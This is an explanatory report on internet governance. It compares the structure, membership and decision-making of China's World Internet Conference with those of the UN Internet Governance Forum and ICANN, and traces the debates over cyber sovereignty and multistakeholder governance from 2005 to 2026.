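# The World Internet Conference and the UN Internet Governance Forum: two models of internet and AI governance

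## How the three bodies work and who decides in them

The World Internet Conference (WIC) is an association headquartered in Beijing. It grew out of the Wuzhen Summit, a yearly conference on internet technology and policy that China first organized in 2014 in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. The summit is still its main event. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which first met in 2006, is the United Nations' open forum for discussing internet policy. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the domain names and numerical addresses computers use to find each other.

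Researchers usually sort these bodies by two models. In the multilateral model, states negotiate and decide, usually through the UN, and others advise. In the multistakeholder model, governments, companies, civil society, engineers and academics all help shape policy. The IGF and ICANN follow the multistakeholder model. The Chinese government prefers the multilateral one, and ties that preference to cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that a state has supreme authority over the networks, data and online activity within its borders. Its internet regulator and censor, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), hosts the Wuzhen Summit. Premier Li Qiang called for improving the "multilateral cyberspace governance system" when he opened the 2026 summit, according to China Daily's *WIC Wuzhen Summit* (2026).

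The WIC is hard to classify because its structure has little in common with the model its hosts promote. Its members are companies, institutes and individuals, and it is not based on a treaty.

### The UN definition of 2005

Both camps cite the same sentence from the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005). The UN Secretary-General set up the group after the first half of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. In Geneva, the heads of state agreed that the internet was important but disagreed about whether the existing institutions were fit to manage it, so they asked for a group to prepare for the Tunis meeting. The group's 40 members came from governments, business and civil society, and served in a personal capacity and on an equal footing.

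In the group's working definition, internet governance means that governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", develop and apply "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it.

Most of the disagreement is about those last four words. On the multilateral reading, they divide the labour: states make public policy, companies build and run things, and civil society informs and campaigns. The Geneva Declaration of Principles of 2003 supports this reading by calling authority over internet-related public policy "the sovereign right of States". The multistakeholder reading emphasises the first half of the sentence, where the three groups are listed together and all of them govern.

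The working group also listed roles for governments, the private sector and civil society. It gave oversight, the adoption of laws and treaty-making only to governments. But it gave the private sector "participation in national and international policy development" and civil society "engaging in policy processes", and wrote that roles would sometimes overlap. The lists seem to support a middle position, in which only states pass laws and sign treaties but everyone may help shape them. They don't settle who decides on matters that need neither a law nor a treaty, which make up much of ICANN's work, such as whether a new domain ending like ".shop" should exist.

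The word "multilateral" is no clearer. WSIS's *第三章：互联网治理* (2005) ("Chapter three: Internet governance"), a negotiating draft from September, includes a passage that delegates had already agreed. It states that international management of the internet should be multilateral, transparent and democratic, with the full involvement of governments, the private sector, civil society and international organizations, so a government can quote the first half and a campaign group the second. The Internet Governance Forum's Chinese-language leaflet *国家、区域、次区域和青年 IGF 倡议* describes the forum as both multilateral and multistakeholder.

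### The Internet Governance Forum

The working group found that no global forum existed in which all the groups could discuss internet policy together. It recommended creating one, and in November 2005 the states at Tunis asked the Secretary-General to convene it. The forum first met from October 30 to November 2, 2006. The working group had also proposed four alternative schemes for how governments might oversee the internet's core resources, but the states adopted none of them.

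That history explains why the IGF takes no binding decisions. States could not agree on who should control the internet, so they agreed to create a forum for discussing it. The Tunis text gave the forum no oversight function and made its process non-binding. The organizers compile a set of "messages" from the reports of a meeting's sessions. Nobody votes on these messages, and no government or company has to act on them.

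Anyone may register for the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) for free, on site or online. Each year the secretariat issues an open call for session proposals, and ministries, companies, universities and small campaign groups can all respond. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) assesses the proposals and assembles the programme. The UN Secretary-General appoints MAG members from all the stakeholder groups after a public call for nominations. For 2025 he appointed 40 members and, as an exception, chose them from former MAG members and members of the 2005 working group, according to the forum's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026). The MAG and its working groups met more than twenty times that year, and outsiders could comment on the plans in two rounds of open consultations, in February and April.

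Participants have considerable influence over the programme but less over the forum itself. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs administers the secretariat. The General Assembly, where only states vote, sets the IGF's mandate and made the forum permanent in a December 2025 resolution. Governments hosted nineteen of the first twenty annual meetings, and the other took place online during the pandemic. Funding is a weak point. The secretariat is a UN trust-fund project that depends on voluntary contributions, and the host country pays much of the cost of the annual meeting. In its December resolution, the General Assembly also asked for a proposal to make the funding sustainable.

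The twentieth IGF meeting, in Lillestrøm, Norway, in June 2025, drew 3,435 people on site from 165 countries and more than 6,000 online, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Summary* (2025). It had 262 sessions. Although the meeting is open to anyone, not everyone can get to it. The Working Group on Internet Governance complained in 2005 that the cost, frequency and location of global policy meetings kept away people from poorer and more remote places, and that applies to the IGF as much as to earlier meetings.

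### ICANN

ICANN dates from 1998, when the United States government decided to hand the management of domain names to a private non-profit body rather than to a UN agency. It coordinates which top-level domains exist (".com", ".cn", ".org") and which organization runs each. It also hands out large blocks of numerical addresses to five regional registries, which pass them on to network operators, and it keeps the registers of technical codes that internet protocols use. It has no power over what people publish on websites.

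Policy starts in one of three supporting organizations, which cover generic domains such as ".com", country domains such as ".cn", and addresses. In the organization for generic domains, registries, registrars, business users and non-commercial users all have seats on the council. The council asks ICANN's staff for a report on an issue and then decides whether to open a formal process. A working group drafts recommendations, the public comments on them, and the group revises them. If a supermajority of the council then votes in favour, the recommendations go to ICANN's board, which can reject them only if more than two-thirds of the directors find that they are not in the interest of ICANN or its community. Once the board has adopted a policy, ICANN's contracts oblige the companies that run and sell generic domains to follow it.

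More than 180 governments advise ICANN's board through the Governmental Advisory Committee. If they reach consensus, the board can reject their advice only with a 60 percent vote, and it must give its reasons and first look for a solution that both sides can accept. But the committee has only a non-voting liaison on the board, and ICANN's bylaws bar national government officials from serving as directors. The founders limited governments' role because they wanted the people who ran the network to make technical policy, and did not want a vote among states to create or remove a domain.

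The United States was long an exception to that arrangement. The first problem on the 2005 working group's list was that only the US government could authorize changes to the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains. China and many developing countries saw this as proof that "multistakeholder" was a polite name for American control, and their objection was hard to answer until the United States gave up the role in October 2016.

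ICANN funds itself through fees from registries and registrars. The fees depend mostly on the number of domain names they handle, and in the mid-2020s they brought in about $145 million a year. ICANN holds three public meetings a year, which are free and open to anyone and usually draw between one and two thousand people in person.

### The World Internet Conference

The WIC became a standing organization on July 12, 2022. The World Internet Conference, in its own account, names six initiators:

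- GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile operators
- CNCERT, China's national centre for responding to cyber emergencies
- CNNIC, which runs the ".cn" domain
- Alibaba
- Tencent
- Zhijiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou

GSMA is the only initiator from outside China. CNCERT and CNNIC answer to the CAC, and the Zhejiang provincial government helped found Zhijiang Lab, so half of the initiators are Chinese public bodies of some kind.

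Membership has grown since the founding, when state media reported more than 100 members from nearly 20 countries. In June 2024 the World Internet Conference (2024) counted nearly 140 from around 30 countries, and its later count is 190 from around 40. There are six membership categories: initiators, senior members, ordinary members, individuals, non-profit institutions, and "cooperation members", which are small and medium-sized companies from developing countries other than China. A serving or former head of an international organization can apply as an individual. States have no category and cannot join as states, although agencies of the Chinese state belong through CNCERT and CNNIC. One non-profit member, the African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance in Tanzania, brings together members of African parliaments. The World Internet Conference (2024) announced it as a new member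 after the sixth meeting of its Council.

The WIC's legal status is less clear. It describes itself as a "non-profit international and industrial organization", but lawyers generally reserve the term "international organization" for bodies that states create by treaty, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, in which member states decide. The WIC has no such treaty, and in that respect it resembles ICANN more than the ITU. Its published account includes its founding date, headquarters and six initiators, but no registration under Chinese law. Associations in China ordinarily register with the civil affairs authorities and need a government body to supervise them. If the WIC registered this way, the CAC would be the obvious supervisor, but this is a guess.

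On paper the General Assembly, which meets once every five years, is the supreme organ. Between its sessions the Council runs the organization, and a Secretariat does the daily work. The Council admits members, and it was due to meet during the 2026 summit, according to China Daily's *2026 WIC Wuzhen Summit set for November, focusing on openness* (2026). Xinhua's *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕* (刘, 吴 and 许, 2026) lists the approval of the annual report for 2026 and the work plan for 2027 among the summit's results, and it was presumably the Council that approved them. The World Internet Conference has also set up specialized committees under these organs on artificial intelligence, e-commerce and the digitalization of cultural heritage, as well as a working group on data.

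The summit works by invitation. The World Internet Conference lists attendance at Wuzhen among the benefits of membership. The registration notice for the 2024 summit (World Internet Conference, 2024) listed one desk for VIPs and members, another for "other guests", and a third for audiences with a special invitation to particular forums, but none for members of the public without an invitation. The WIC also holds nothing like the IGF's open consultations on the programme. It presented the 2026 agenda, with its 27 sub-forums, at a press conference in Beijing five weeks before the opening.

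About 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions attended the Wuzhen summit in November 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). That is roughly half the number who travelled to Lillestrøm. UN representatives attended the opening, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026), and ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries held their own meeting. These officials came as guests. They do not sit in the WIC's General Assembly, and nothing they discussed in Wuzhen binds their governments.

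| | WIC | IGF | ICANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 190 institutions, companies and individuals from around 40 countries; no states | No membership; open to all stakeholder groups | No membership; three supporting organizations and several advisory committees |
| Who sets the agenda | The WIC's own organs, with the CAC as host | The MAG, after open consultations and a public call for sessions | The supporting organizations, the advisory committees and the board |
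| Who may attend | Members and invited guests | Anyone who registers | Anyone who registers |
| Decisions | Its own work plan and new members; initiatives that bind nobody | None that bind; "messages" from the sessions | Policies that bind domain companies by contract |
| Funding | Its own account gives no source | Voluntary contributions to a UN trust fund; host governments | Fees from registries and registrars |
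| Attendance | About 1,800 (November 2026) | 3,435 on site, over 6,000 online (June 2025) | Usually one to two thousand in person, three times a year |

### Whose organization is the WIC?

Two days after the founding, David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, argued that the WIC was a state body presented as an international one. In the group's *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task* (2022), he predicted that the secretariat would "in all likelihood" operate from inside the CAC, which would make the WIC "a limb of the Party's formal external propaganda apparatus". He expected foreign executives and experts to join to gain access to the Chinese market and to serve as token supporters of an agenda that puts the interests of states above the rights of users.

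The WIC, by contrast, says its platform, "starting in China, belongs to the internet community of the world," and lists promoting dialogue "among multi-stakeholders" as one of its missions. An undated WIC list, which appears to be the roll of its High-level Advisory Committee, includes Francis Gurry, a former head of the UN's intellectual property agency, as WIC vice-chair. It also includes internet pioneers from Japan, South Korea, France, Germany and Ghana, and Paul Wilson, then head of APNIC, the regional registry that distributes internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific. These people know the multistakeholder system from experience, and it would be odd to call all of them unwitting, as Bandurski did the foreign figures he expected to take part.

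The same list, however, names Zhuang Rongwen, the minister in charge of the CAC, as chair of the WIC. The secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, is a former deputy head of the CAC. The CAC also co-hosted a forum at the 2026 summit with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on cyberspace cooperation under China's Global Governance Initiative, according to 光明网's *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会全球治理倡议网络空间合作论坛举行* (2026). A deputy head of the CAC spoke there alongside a minister from Cape Verde and a telecommunications official from Tajikistan, and representatives of the Red Cross and GSMA joined the discussion. The forum ended with a chair's statement, a form diplomats use when participants have not negotiated a common text.

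The evidence mostly supports Bandurski's broader charge that the Chinese state leads the organization, but it doesn't prove his specific prediction about where the secretariat sits and who runs it from day to day. The foreign members' influence is harder to judge because the organ above the Council meets only once every five years.

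## The early Wuzhen summits and ICANN

### The draft declaration of 2014

The first Wuzhen conference, in November 2014, ended without a declaration. At 11 p.m. on the second evening, the organizers slipped a draft under delegates' hotel room doors. Silicon Republic reported that they wanted any changes by 8 the next morning, although many guests had already checked out. Chang (2014), reporting from Beijing, wrote that the overseas attendees revolted and the organizers dropped the text. In HuffPost's milder version, the closing speakers did not mention it.

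The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014) printed all nine points. Most would have been uncontroversial, such as those on more bandwidth, cloud computing and the protection of children. In the second, the organizers asked states to "respect Internet sovereignty of all countries" and each country's right to develop, use and govern the internet. In the preamble, they called for a governance system of "multilateralism, democracy and transparency". This wording echoes the first half of the passage agreed at WSIS, but the organizers left out the second half, about involving companies and civil society.

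At least one delegate, Izumi Aizu, objected in writing. He told the organizers that he was enjoying the event and agreed with its theme of governance for all, but had a reservation about the declaration. Mueller (2014), in *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit*, forwarded the message to a mailing list. Its timestamp converts to just before 10 a.m. in China, about two hours after the deadline.

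A year later the organizing committee published a "Wuzhen Initiative" in its own name, which needed nobody's consent.

### What cyber sovereignty means

Xi Jinping, China's president, opened the second conference in person on December 16, 2015. His audience included the president of Pakistan and the prime ministers of Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Xi (2015), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, put forward four principles for reforming global internet governance:

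- respect for cyber sovereignty
- peace and security
- openness and cooperation
- good order

Xi derived the first principle from the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter. He said each country may choose its own path of cyber development, model of regulation and internet policies, and may take part in international governance "on an equal footing". No country should pursue "cyber hegemony" or interfere in another's internal affairs, he said. On good order, he acknowledged that users have a right to express their views, and added that states must govern cyberspace by law.

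The speech also contained five proposals: build infrastructure, create an online platform for cultural exchange, develop the digital economy, maintain security, and build a fairer governance system. The last proposal bears on ICANN. Xi asked for "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation" and listed the parties as governments, international organizations, internet companies, technical communities, non-government institutions and individual citizens. But he mentioned only "all countries" when discussing who should formulate the rules. This is the multilateral model with broad consultation. Xi still cited the four principles and five proposals in his video address to the 2023 summit, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Delivers a Video Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2023).

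Three Chinese institutions, two of them research institutes and the third Wuhan University, turned the first principle into a list of rights in the World Internet Conference's *Network Sovereignty* (2019). They defined sovereignty in cyberspace as a state's supremacy and independence over "cyber entities, behavior, infrastructure, information, and governance in its territory". Four rights follow from it:

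- **Independence.** A state chooses its own path, regulation and policies "free from any external interference".
- **Equality.** A state takes part in global governance on an equal footing and helps to write the international rules.
- **Jurisdiction.** A state may legislate for the infrastructure, entities, behaviour and information in its territory, administer them, and try cases about them in its courts.
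- **Self-defence.** A state may take lawful measures, within the UN Charter, against infringement from outside.

Yang (2024) reports in *World Internet Conference and China's Promotion of Cyber Sovereignty* that the second edition added duties, such as not harming other countries' interests and exercising due diligence. The third edition argued that cyber sovereignty is an independent principle of international law even if countries define it differently. Yang concludes that Chinese officials are trying to turn a political slogan into a legal principle that could apply everywhere.

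At home, the important word in the 2019 definition is "information". If a state has jurisdiction over the information in its territory, it may delete posts and block foreign websites, and the right of independence lets it treat complaints from abroad as interference. China was already censoring politically sensitive material and blocking Facebook, Twitter and Google, while delegates in Wuzhen had unfettered access, Capital FM (2015) reported from the second conference. Under the 2019 text, states should also protect their citizens' legal rights online, but this is a weak limit because the state makes the law that defines those rights.

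Internationally, the doctrine means that states should have equal control over the internet's basic resources, though the official texts are less explicit. Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, was more explicit in Wuzhen in 2015. According to Yang, he said all countries should have equal access to internet management, and that the work should proceed under the UN and build on the ITU. Neither Xi's speech nor the 2019 paper mentions ICANN or the root zone. But if states are to have an equal say over domain names and addresses, a private board on which no government has a vote can't make the final decisions.

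Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar of internet governance who had just left ICANN's board, objected to the doctrine on legal grounds. In CircleID's *IGF, WSIS 10+ & WIC*, he argued that international law contains no "absolute sovereignty". Sovereign equality is one of seven principles that the UN General Assembly set out in 1970, and states have to read it alongside the others, including the duty to cooperate. The Chinese texts agree with some of this, since they also list cooperation and the rule of law. But Kleinwächter reads the 2005 UN definition, with its shared "decision-making procedures", as a move towards "shared sovereignty", in which governments decide together with everyone else. The Chinese texts offer non-state groups participation but leave the rule-making to countries.

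### Chehadé and the senators

ICANN had the most to lose from equal state control. Its chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, spoke at the opening in Wuzhen in 2014 and returned in 2015 with a member of ICANN's board. Xinhua, the state news agency, announced on December 18, 2015, that he and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, were co-chairs of a new committee advising the conference's organizers (*High-level advisory committee established for World Internet Conference*, 2015).

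Among the other members, Chehadé pointed to executives from Microsoft, Nokia and the Brookings Institution. The Internet Governance Project (2016), a group of academics who support the multistakeholder model, pointed instead to an adviser to Iran's communications ministry and to Fang Binxing, the architect of China's Great Firewall.

ICANN board member Bruce Tonkin told colleagues that the organizers announced the appointment after the conference, Chehadé then briefed the board on a call, and he later wrote a blog post explaining that he had accepted in a personal capacity. Tonkin's message, *Follow-up from the Word Internet Conference in China* (2015), did not say whether the board had known beforehand. CircleID's *ICANN Hugs China's Multilateral Internet Governance Initiative* (2016) accused Chehadé of taking the role while he was in Wuzhen on ICANN's behalf and at its expense, without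 first telling the board.

Three Republican US senators, Ted Cruz, James Lankford and Mike Lee, wrote to him on February 4, 2016. They asked when he had told the board and the US government, and whether his participation made ICANN "complicit in the Chinese censorship regime". He replied on February 19, in a letter published as ICANN (2016), that the role would begin after he left ICANN in March, that it was unpaid, and that the conference would cover his travel. He intended to use the role to argue for multistakeholder governance and a single open internet. He wrote that ICANN could not ignore challenges to its model and had to be "present for those tough conversations". He had also promised to leave the committee if it did not support inclusivity, according to The Daily Signal's *Internet Governance CEO Under Fire for Role in Chinese Conference*.

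Chehadé left several of the questions unanswered. He told the senators that his first meeting as co-chair would take place later in 2016, but Xinhua had reported that the committee held its first meeting in Wuzhen the previous December. Cruz's office replied that either the Chinese side had misreported its own conference or Chehadé wasn't being completely honest (CircleID, 2016). Xinhua may have described an informal gathering as the first meeting, but Chehadé never offered that explanation. By April 4 the senators were writing to ICANN's chairman to repeat their questions (Office of Senator Ted Cruz, *ICANN Is Stonewalling the U.S. Congress*, 2016).

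His argument for going held only if a critic inside the committee could change something. The first test was the November 2016 summit, and the Internet Governance Project found no sign of wider debate in its programme.

### The end of US oversight

The quarrel over Chehadé mattered in Washington because the United States was about to give up its oversight of ICANN. ICANN did its core work, known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions, under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. In March 2014 the department asked ICANN to convene all the stakeholder groups to draft a replacement for the government's oversight. Cruz was sceptical of the change, and Congress had blocked it until the end of September 2016. Chehadé told the senators that failing to complete it that year could fragment the internet.

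The contract expired on October 1, 2016. ICANN's announcement described the change as a transfer "to the private-sector" (circulated in Jett, 2016, *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community*). No other government or UN agency took over the American role.

That answered only half of China's complaint. The United States lost its privilege, but other states gained no control. Governments were now equal in that all of them could only advise. Peixi Xu, a professor at the Communication University of China, reported in CircleID's *From ICANN57 Hyderabad to the 3rd WIC Wuzhen Summit* that colleagues had called the transition the commercialization of ICANN, and that one professor at Fudan University had called it a setback. Xu blamed a misunderstanding of the word "privatization", which in ICANN's usage covers academics and civil society as well as business. That may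 explain the talk of commercialization, but anyone who thinks states should run the system equally would still be disappointed by a handover to non-state groups.

### The meeting of June 2025

After Chehadé left ICANN, its head of China and two board members still attended the 2016 Wuzhen summit, according to an ICANN post quoted by DomainMondo. On June 25, 2025, ICANN's CEO, Kurtis Lindqvist, met the WIC's secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, during the IGF meeting in Norway.

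In the WIC's report, which China Daily (2025) carried, Ren thanked ICANN for a decade of participation and invited Lindqvist to the Wuzhen Summit. Lindqvist praised the WIC for fostering international exchange, invited Ren to ICANN's events, and expressed interest in closer cooperation with the WIC "to advance the multi-stakeholder governance model of the internet". The wording varies between copies. China Daily's *Ren Xianliang meets with ICANN president & CEO* (2025), which went out on a newswire the next day, calls ICANN an "active participant" that had offered the WIC "significant support", while the other copy calls it only "a participant" and doesn't mention support.

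In *Reinforcing What Works*, a post about the week on ICANN's blog, McGilley and Oluoch (2025) write that ICANN's delegation held more than 30 bilateral meetings with governments, businesses and others, but they don't name the WIC. The talk with Ren was presumably one of these meetings. The WIC is therefore the only source for Lindqvist's reported interest in cooperation, and the two may have only exchanged polite invitations.

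### Was there a multistakeholder turn?

Kleinwächter sorted the three big internet meetings of late 2015 by who controlled them. The IGF was multistakeholder, while the UN's ten-year review of WSIS was multilateral because governments negotiated the final text behind closed doors. He called Wuzhen "unilateral" because the Chinese government drafted the programme, invited the speakers and announced the summary, and the non-governmental guests were "handpicked". Still, he found the event's atmosphere rather open and welcomed a Chinese voice in the debate. He noted that the organizers included protections for privacy and intellectual property in the 2015 Wuzhen Initiative but omitted freedom of expression and avoided the word "multistakeholder", which appears more than 20 times in the UN's review text.

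Others made similar complaints. Fang Kecheng, a Chinese former journalist, wrote in *Diplomacy is the Point of China's World Internet Conference* (2015) that the guest list included no civil society groups. In *Final Thoughts on China's World Internet Conference*, Segal described panels so crowded that speakers rarely answered each other, though he had heard that a closed session on cybersecurity was livelier.

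After the 2016 summit Xu offered a more favourable reading, calling it "only half true" that Wuzhen promotes multilateralism and cyber sovereignty. He argued that in 2014 China was expressing anger at the American surveillance that Edward Snowden had revealed, and that in 2015 it used sovereignty to defend itself. In 2016 the organizers adopted phrases such as "multi-parties" and "multi-actors" to show support for the multistakeholder model. Xu called this a "multistakeholder turn", but conceded that it was more an awareness of the model than the real thing.

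The Internet Governance Project had just dismissed the summit as propaganda, but it took him seriously enough to reconsider. It found a passage in the summit's English report predicting that "multilateral and multi-parties participation will become the norm", though it called the change only "a slight bend in the road". The more nationalistic statements had appeared in Chinese, which far more Chinese people would read. A Western participant described six-minute speeches with no questions from the audience. Another attendee said the advisory committee had asked for all participants to discuss and approve the summit's statement, but this did not happen.

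The dates also weaken Xu's argument for a turn in 2016. Xi had already asked for "multi-party participation" in 2015, with almost the same list of groups as the 2016 report, in the speech that made cyber sovereignty the first principle. A change in procedure would have shown a real turn, but the only request for one that became public failed.

### Counting the words

To determine what the WIC promotes, Yang collected the conference's official documents and 906 reports about it from the global edition of China Daily, covering January 2014 to August 2023. She used language-processing software to find the most frequent words and phrases, measure the tone of the reports and track certain words over time.

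In the China Daily reports, Yang counted "technology" 1,462 times, "security" 931, "government" 610, "sovereignty" 179, "multilateralism" 16 and "multistakeholder" zero. She interprets the zero as a lack of interest in involving other groups. That conclusion is probably premature, because China Daily spelled the word "multi-stakeholder" in its report of the Lindqvist meeting, and a search for the unhyphenated form could miss it. "Human right" also had a count of zero, as any two-word phrase would if the program counted only single words.

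The word "sovereignty" comes up about once in every five reports and isn't among the 80 most frequent words in either collection, whereas "development" is the second most frequent word in the official documents. These counts make it harder to describe Wuzhen as simply a campaign for sovereignty. They fit Yang's main argument that China presents sovereignty to developing countries in language they already accept.

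She argues that much of that language comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of now 120 states that began among newly independent countries unwilling to side with either superpower in the Cold War. Xi's four principles recall the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China proposed to its neighbours in the 1950s and which include respect for sovereignty and non-intervention. Fang reported in 2015 that the scholar Wang Yiwei had drawn the same comparison in the overseas edition of the People's Daily. Fang responded that China was a weak newcomer in the 1950s but is now a major power, so it now uses the old language for a different purpose.

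Yang also listed more than 60 governments that regularly took part in Wuzhen and found that most belong to the movement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 120 of the UN's 193 members belong to it, and so would most countries on almost any broad list. She also sees a sign of influence in the 2018 vote for a new UN working group on state conduct online, since 52 of the 119 states that voted for it were frequent attendees. But China and Russia had been proposing a code of conduct at the UN since 2011, three years before the first Wuzhen conference, so states that already agreed with them may have accepted the invitations and voted for the resolution. Yang acknowledges that she did not examine how effective the promotion was.

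### From cyber sovereignty to digital sovereignty

In July 2026 China submitted a position paper to the first plenary meeting of a new permanent UN body on the security of information technology. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) added "digital sovereignty" to the doctrine as the next principle after cyber sovereignty.

Under the new principle, every country has the right to choose its own path in AI and its own AI technologies, products and services, and "no country should be forced to take sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). In 2015 Xi was mostly defending a state's right to regulate the network inside its borders. The 2026 text also defends a state's right to buy from any supplier, which suits China because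 it sells AI abroad and faces American restrictions. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University connected the principle to such restrictions in China Daily's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026), saying its practical value lay in dismantling "small yard, high fence" barriers, meaning tight controls on a few key technologies.

On governance, the ministry repeated the call for a "multilateral, democratic, and transparent" system that the organizers had pushed under the hotel doors in 2014. Xi had asked for multi-party participation, but the ministry was more explicit about who leads. It asked for "the leading role of the government and participation of all stakeholders", and added that "state governance should not be replaced by private sector governance". The ministry didn't mention ICANN and may have had AI companies in mind. Read literally, though, its statement about private sector governance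 rules out the October 2016 arrangement, in which the US government handed its role to what ICANN itself called the private sector.

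## The Global Digital Compact, the ITU and the UN review of 2025

UN member states negotiated two agreements on digital policy between 2023 and 2025. They adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 and finished the twenty-year review of WSIS in December 2025. The Chinese government argued for the multilateral model while the UN was preparing the Compact, and during the review a large bloc of developing countries asked for a bigger role for governments. The WIC also took part, but mostly on other subjects.

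### The WIC's proposals for the Compact

The UN proposed the Compact in September 2021 and invited governments, companies and campaign groups to send ideas under seven themes. The WIC held a symposium on the Compact in Beijing in March 2023 and submitted proposals with 15 companies and institutions in April (World Internet Conference, *WIC submits proposals for Global Digital Compact to UN*, 2023). The proposals covered connectivity, data protection, discrimination and misleading content, the regulation of AI, and digital commons. The WIC also published the dates of the UN's online discussions and encouraged readers to sign up.

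A month later China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the government's own contribution, *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023). It used all seven of the UN's themes as headings, including internet fragmentation and human rights online, which the WIC had left out. Those two themes bear most directly on cyber sovereignty.

On fragmentation, the foreign ministry asked states to write common rules under the UN and not to block the supply of technology on security grounds. On human rights, it called the right to development "the primary and basic human right" and said states may regulate online information to protect public order and national security. These more contentious parts of China's position reached the UN through the ministry rather than the WIC, perhaps because the WIC and its 15 partners could not agree on them or because the organizers preferred to leave them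 to diplomats.

The ministry was also more explicit about the internet's core than Xi had been in 2015. It called for "equitable distribution and joint management of basic Internet resources", a phrase that usually covers domain names, numerical addresses and the root servers that direct computers to them. Under its proposal, all member states would make the rules through the UN, and companies, engineers and civil groups could "play their part commensurate with their roles and responsibilities".

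Joint management would at least put governments above ICANN's board, though the ministry did not name ICANN or propose a body to replace it. The ministry argued, partly on security grounds, that no state should use its power over internet resources to cut off another. That worry remained after US oversight ended in 2016 because ICANN is still subject to American law.

### What the Compact adopted

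In the Compact, an annex to the wider Pact for the Future, states recognized that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature" and did not adopt joint management. They described the IGF as the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance and committed to supporting it. They also promised to work against fragmentation and to refrain from internet shutdowns. The Compact is not legally binding.

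States kept one provision the multilateral camp wanted, reaffirming that internet governance should follow the WSIS agreements of 2003 and 2005, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation".

Enhanced cooperation is a commitment from the Tunis summit, where states agreed that governments should be able to carry out their roles in international public policy on the internet "on an equal footing", though not in day-to-day technical work. They did not say how. Some governments, including Iran's, see this as an unfulfilled promise of a process in which governments decide together. Supporters of the multistakeholder model tend to reply that governments already cooperate in the IGF, in ICANN's advisory committee and elsewhere, so no new body is needed. The UN set up two working groups to settle the matter, and the second ended in early 2018 without agreed recommendations.

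### The WIC at the IGF

By the time the WSIS review began in earnest, the WIC was also working inside the multistakeholder system. It held an open forum on the digital divide in the Global South at the IGF meeting in Lillestrøm on June 24, 2025, the day before the WIC's secretary-general met ICANN's chief executive. According to China Daily (2025), the speakers included Li Junhua, the head of the UN department that runs the IGF's secretariat, and Tripti Sinha, the chair of ICANN's board. Ren Xianliang spoke for the WIC, and Qi Xiaoxia, who runs international cooperation at the CAC, spoke for the regulator.

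Judging by that report, the speakers discussed training, the cost of new technology and international cooperation, and nobody argued about who should control domain names. The subject probably helped, because almost everyone at the UN wants to narrow the digital divide. An ICANN chair and a Chinese regulator can discuss it on the same panel without either changing position. The WIC gained a respectable platform and used the IGF as any other participant would.

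### How the wording of the review changed

The ambassadors of Albania and Kenya led the negotiations on the WSIS review and published successive drafts. Comparing these drafts shows what each side gained and lost on internet governance.

| Text | Principle for internet governance | Status of the IGF | Future funding of the IGF | Dialogue among governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | "Multilateral, transparent, democratic and multi-stakeholder"; rejects state-controlled architectures | Permanent | Secretary-General to make proposals | None |
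| November 7 | "Global and multistakeholder" | Permanent | As before | None |
| December 3 | As before | Permanent, with a UN secretariat and "appropriate" resources | Proposal for a mix of core UN money and voluntary contributions | None |
| December 13 | As before | As before | Proposal, with no mix specified | A "segment", open to all stakeholders |
| December 17, adopted | As before | As before | As before | A "dialogue", with the participation of all stakeholders |

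The starting point was the ten-year review of 2015, in which states agreed that managing the internet includes "multilateral, transparent, democratic and multi-stakeholder processes". This wording included a term that each camp favoured. The United Nations' *Zero Draft* of 2025 repeated it, but added a sentence in which states would "reject models of state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures". China would have found that hard to sign, since critics describe its own network in much the same terms.

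The first revision, dated November 7, dropped both passages (United Nations, 2025). The facilitators replaced them with the Compact's sentence that internet governance must continue to be "global and multistakeholder in nature". This looks like a trade in which supporters of the multilateral model lost the adjective they favoured and their opponents lost the criticism of state control. But the drafts don't show who asked for which deletion, and the facilitators may simply have preferred a sentence that every government had accepted fourteen months earlier.

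That sentence remained in the final text, where it opens paragraph 91 of resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). The word "multilateral" does not appear in any of the resolution's sixteen paragraphs on internet governance, whereas in 2015 states put it first in the list. By using the phrase "must continue", states also accepted that the existing arrangements, including ICANN, are already multistakeholder.

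In the second half of paragraph 91, by contrast, states reaffirmed the Geneva and Tunis agreements, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation", so a government that thinks the 2005 promise is still unfulfilled can keep pressing for it. In paragraph 88 they also repeated the 2005 definition of internet governance, including the disputed phrase "in their respective roles". But they created no new process for enhanced cooperation, and in paragraph 92 they only recalled the work of the failed working group.

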